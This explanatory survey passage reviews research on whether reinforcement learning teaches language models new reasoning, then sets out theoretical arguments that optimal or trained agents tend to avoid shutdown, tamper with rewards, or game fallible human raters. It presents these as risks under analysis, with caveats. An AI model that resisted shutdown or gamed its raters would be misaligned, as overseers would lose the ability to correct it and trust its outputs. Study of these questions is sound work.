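If training can only reinforce what the model samples, it may never teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

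Training can easily raise a model's average success rate while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Its average is 16 per cent, and it would almost certainly solve both problems at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45 per cent but pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. The best policy for this reward solves both problems every time, so the drop in pass@256 comes from training and not from the objective.

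In theory, a KL penalty should make such losses smaller, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps the reference model's variety of correct solutions. But when Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it. Raising the sampling temperature to restore the original randomness also failed to close the gap with the base model.

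Part of the loss of variety may come from the way a network shares parameters. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) calculates how an update on one response changes the probabilities in another context. One part of the change is proportional to the similarity between the network's internal states in the two contexts, which averages a cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B. When this similarity is positive, rewarding a token in one context makes this part push the model towards that token more than any other in the second context too. Because the model mostly samples tokens it already favours, rewards tend to make it more confident. A second part of the change distinguishes better between contexts, and the analysis doesn't determine which part dominates.

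Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make correct answers easier to sample but add no fundamentally new reasoning, whereas imitating a stronger model does extend what a model can solve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a related finding that training hardly changes the probabilities at most token positions. But a few changes can be enough to make a large difference. Suppose a solution depends on ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.1, and the rest are nearly certain. The base model writes it once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each of the ten probabilities to 0.9, the model writes it 35 per cent of the time, even though the base model could already produce every token. A language model gives every text some probability, so whether an ability is "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows.

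In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues object that pass@k also counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and they checked its reliability manually. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection by reading solutions themselves. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct derivation. For the much harder AIME problems, five of six did, but six problems are too few to decide the question.

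Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it scores only the answer. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's derivations are sound, and sound derivations reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time while unsound ones reach it 30 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.42, so before normalisation a sound derivation has an average advantage of $+0.48$ and an unsound one $-0.12$. The theorem assumes that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning and that some attempts succeed and others fail, so it doesn't apply to problems the model never solves.

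Other replies use problems beyond the base model's reach. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote programming puzzles in an invented syntax. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.03 per cent. Rewarding only full solutions produced no improvement. They then rewarded the share of test cases passed before switching back to rewarding only full solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 further steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. In separate tests of transfer, trained models had some success with harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, but mostly failed when a problem required a different kind of solution.

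Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled the pretraining, training models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Much easier or harder training problems didn't bring such gains. Transfer to a new setting, such as a story about different things with the same arithmetic, also depended on pretraining. It failed when 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data came from the new setting, but 1 per cent was enough.

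These results largely agree with Yue and colleagues' findings. Popular maths benchmarks resemble pretraining data, so most gains there come from sampling known solutions more reliably. New abilities appear when the model can achieve at least some successes or partial successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make this possible on harder problems by adding a few worked solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on solutions to them, and continued with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new ability presumably came from the stronger model. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, don't use a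 stronger model. They first train the model only to avoid its own wrong answers, with the question removed from the context, and then switch to GRPO. This gave higher pass@k than GRPO alone. All these experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't show how much the largest training runs add.

### Do optimal policies seek power?

The best-known safety argument from MDP theory concerns optimal policies. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines the power of a state as the best value attainable from it, averaged over many possible reward functions (leaving out the state's own reward and rescaling for the discount). An agent has more power in states from which it can do well at many different goals.

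Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in one of three states, A, B or C. Rewards depend only on the state, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards to "off", A, B and C. In 18 of them, the highest reward falls on A, B or C, so the best policy stays on. In the other six, it falls on "off", so the best policy switches the agent off.

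Suppose the options left after one action contain a copy of the options left after a second action, up to a relabelling of states. The general theorem says that, among all the reward functions made by shuffling a given reward function's values between states, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, which turns each reward function that favours the second action into one that favours the first. The theorem applies only to optimal policies in finite, fully observed MDPs. If the agent discounts future rewards, the copy must also match in timing, so the result for shutdown is simplest when the agent maximises its long-run average reward.

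"Most reward functions" therefore refers to a count of shuffled rewards. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling, so the count can be a poor guide to the ones they choose. For example, nearly all possible responses of up to 1,000 tokens have exactly the maximum length. Shuffling their scores would almost always give the top score to a response of that length. Trained models usually stop much earlier, because pretraining favours texts that end and developers reward answers that do. The theorem is good evidence that keeping options open is useful for many goals, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular training run will produce an agent that resists shutdown.

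In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove similar results without assuming optimality. Their results cover any decision procedure that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, such as the reward function. One example is an agent that chooses each final state with probability proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the state's reward. If the four final states have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, the agent is more likely than not to switch itself off only when "off" has the reward of 3, which happens in a quarter of the possible assignments. Whether training can be redirected this freely is an empirical question. No reward that Clay and colleagues tried could direct Qwen3-8B to the film quotation, so a model's starting point limits which outcomes a change of reward can bring about.

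### Is reward the model's goal?

Turner himself raised a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Arguments from optimal policies often assume that a trained agent tries to maximise reward. But in a policy gradient method, reward multiplies an update that strengthens whatever computation produced the sampled action, and nothing in the algorithm requires the network to represent reward or prefer it. An assistant rewarded for solving requests may come to pursue solved requests, thanks from users, or nothing one could call a goal.

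This matters for reward tampering. Tampering may be the best policy, as in the earlier example where it was worth 90 and honest work 50. But if tampering takes ten unusual actions, each with a probability of 1 per cent under the starting policy, it happens on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Training will then strengthen honest work, and may produce an agent with no tendency to tamper even when it could. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. An agent that plans by predicting its future reward and choosing the plan with the highest prediction does have reward as its target.

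The objection doesn't remove the danger of faulty rewards. If a model exploits a gap in a test suite, training makes the exploit more likely, whatever the model represents internally. A language model may also have read about reward hacking before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it need not stumble on ten unusual actions by chance. Cotra (2022) argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that because human raters make mistakes, a model that works out what they will score highly earns more reward than one that is simply honest. Training would then favour the first kind of model whenever both appear among the samples, except on prompts where honest answers also score highest, because there the two behave alike and earn the same reward.

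In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) assume that training gives an agent one of the many goals consistent with the rewards it received, and prove that the agent is likely to avoid being shut down in a new situation where it can. The training rewards don't constrain how much the goal values states that didn't come up in training, so the symmetry argument can apply to those states. This result doesn't require the agent to want reward, and it covers behaviour outside the training data. However, it still assumes that the trained network competently pursues a single goal in situations it has never met, and Turner's objection gives reason to doubt that as well.
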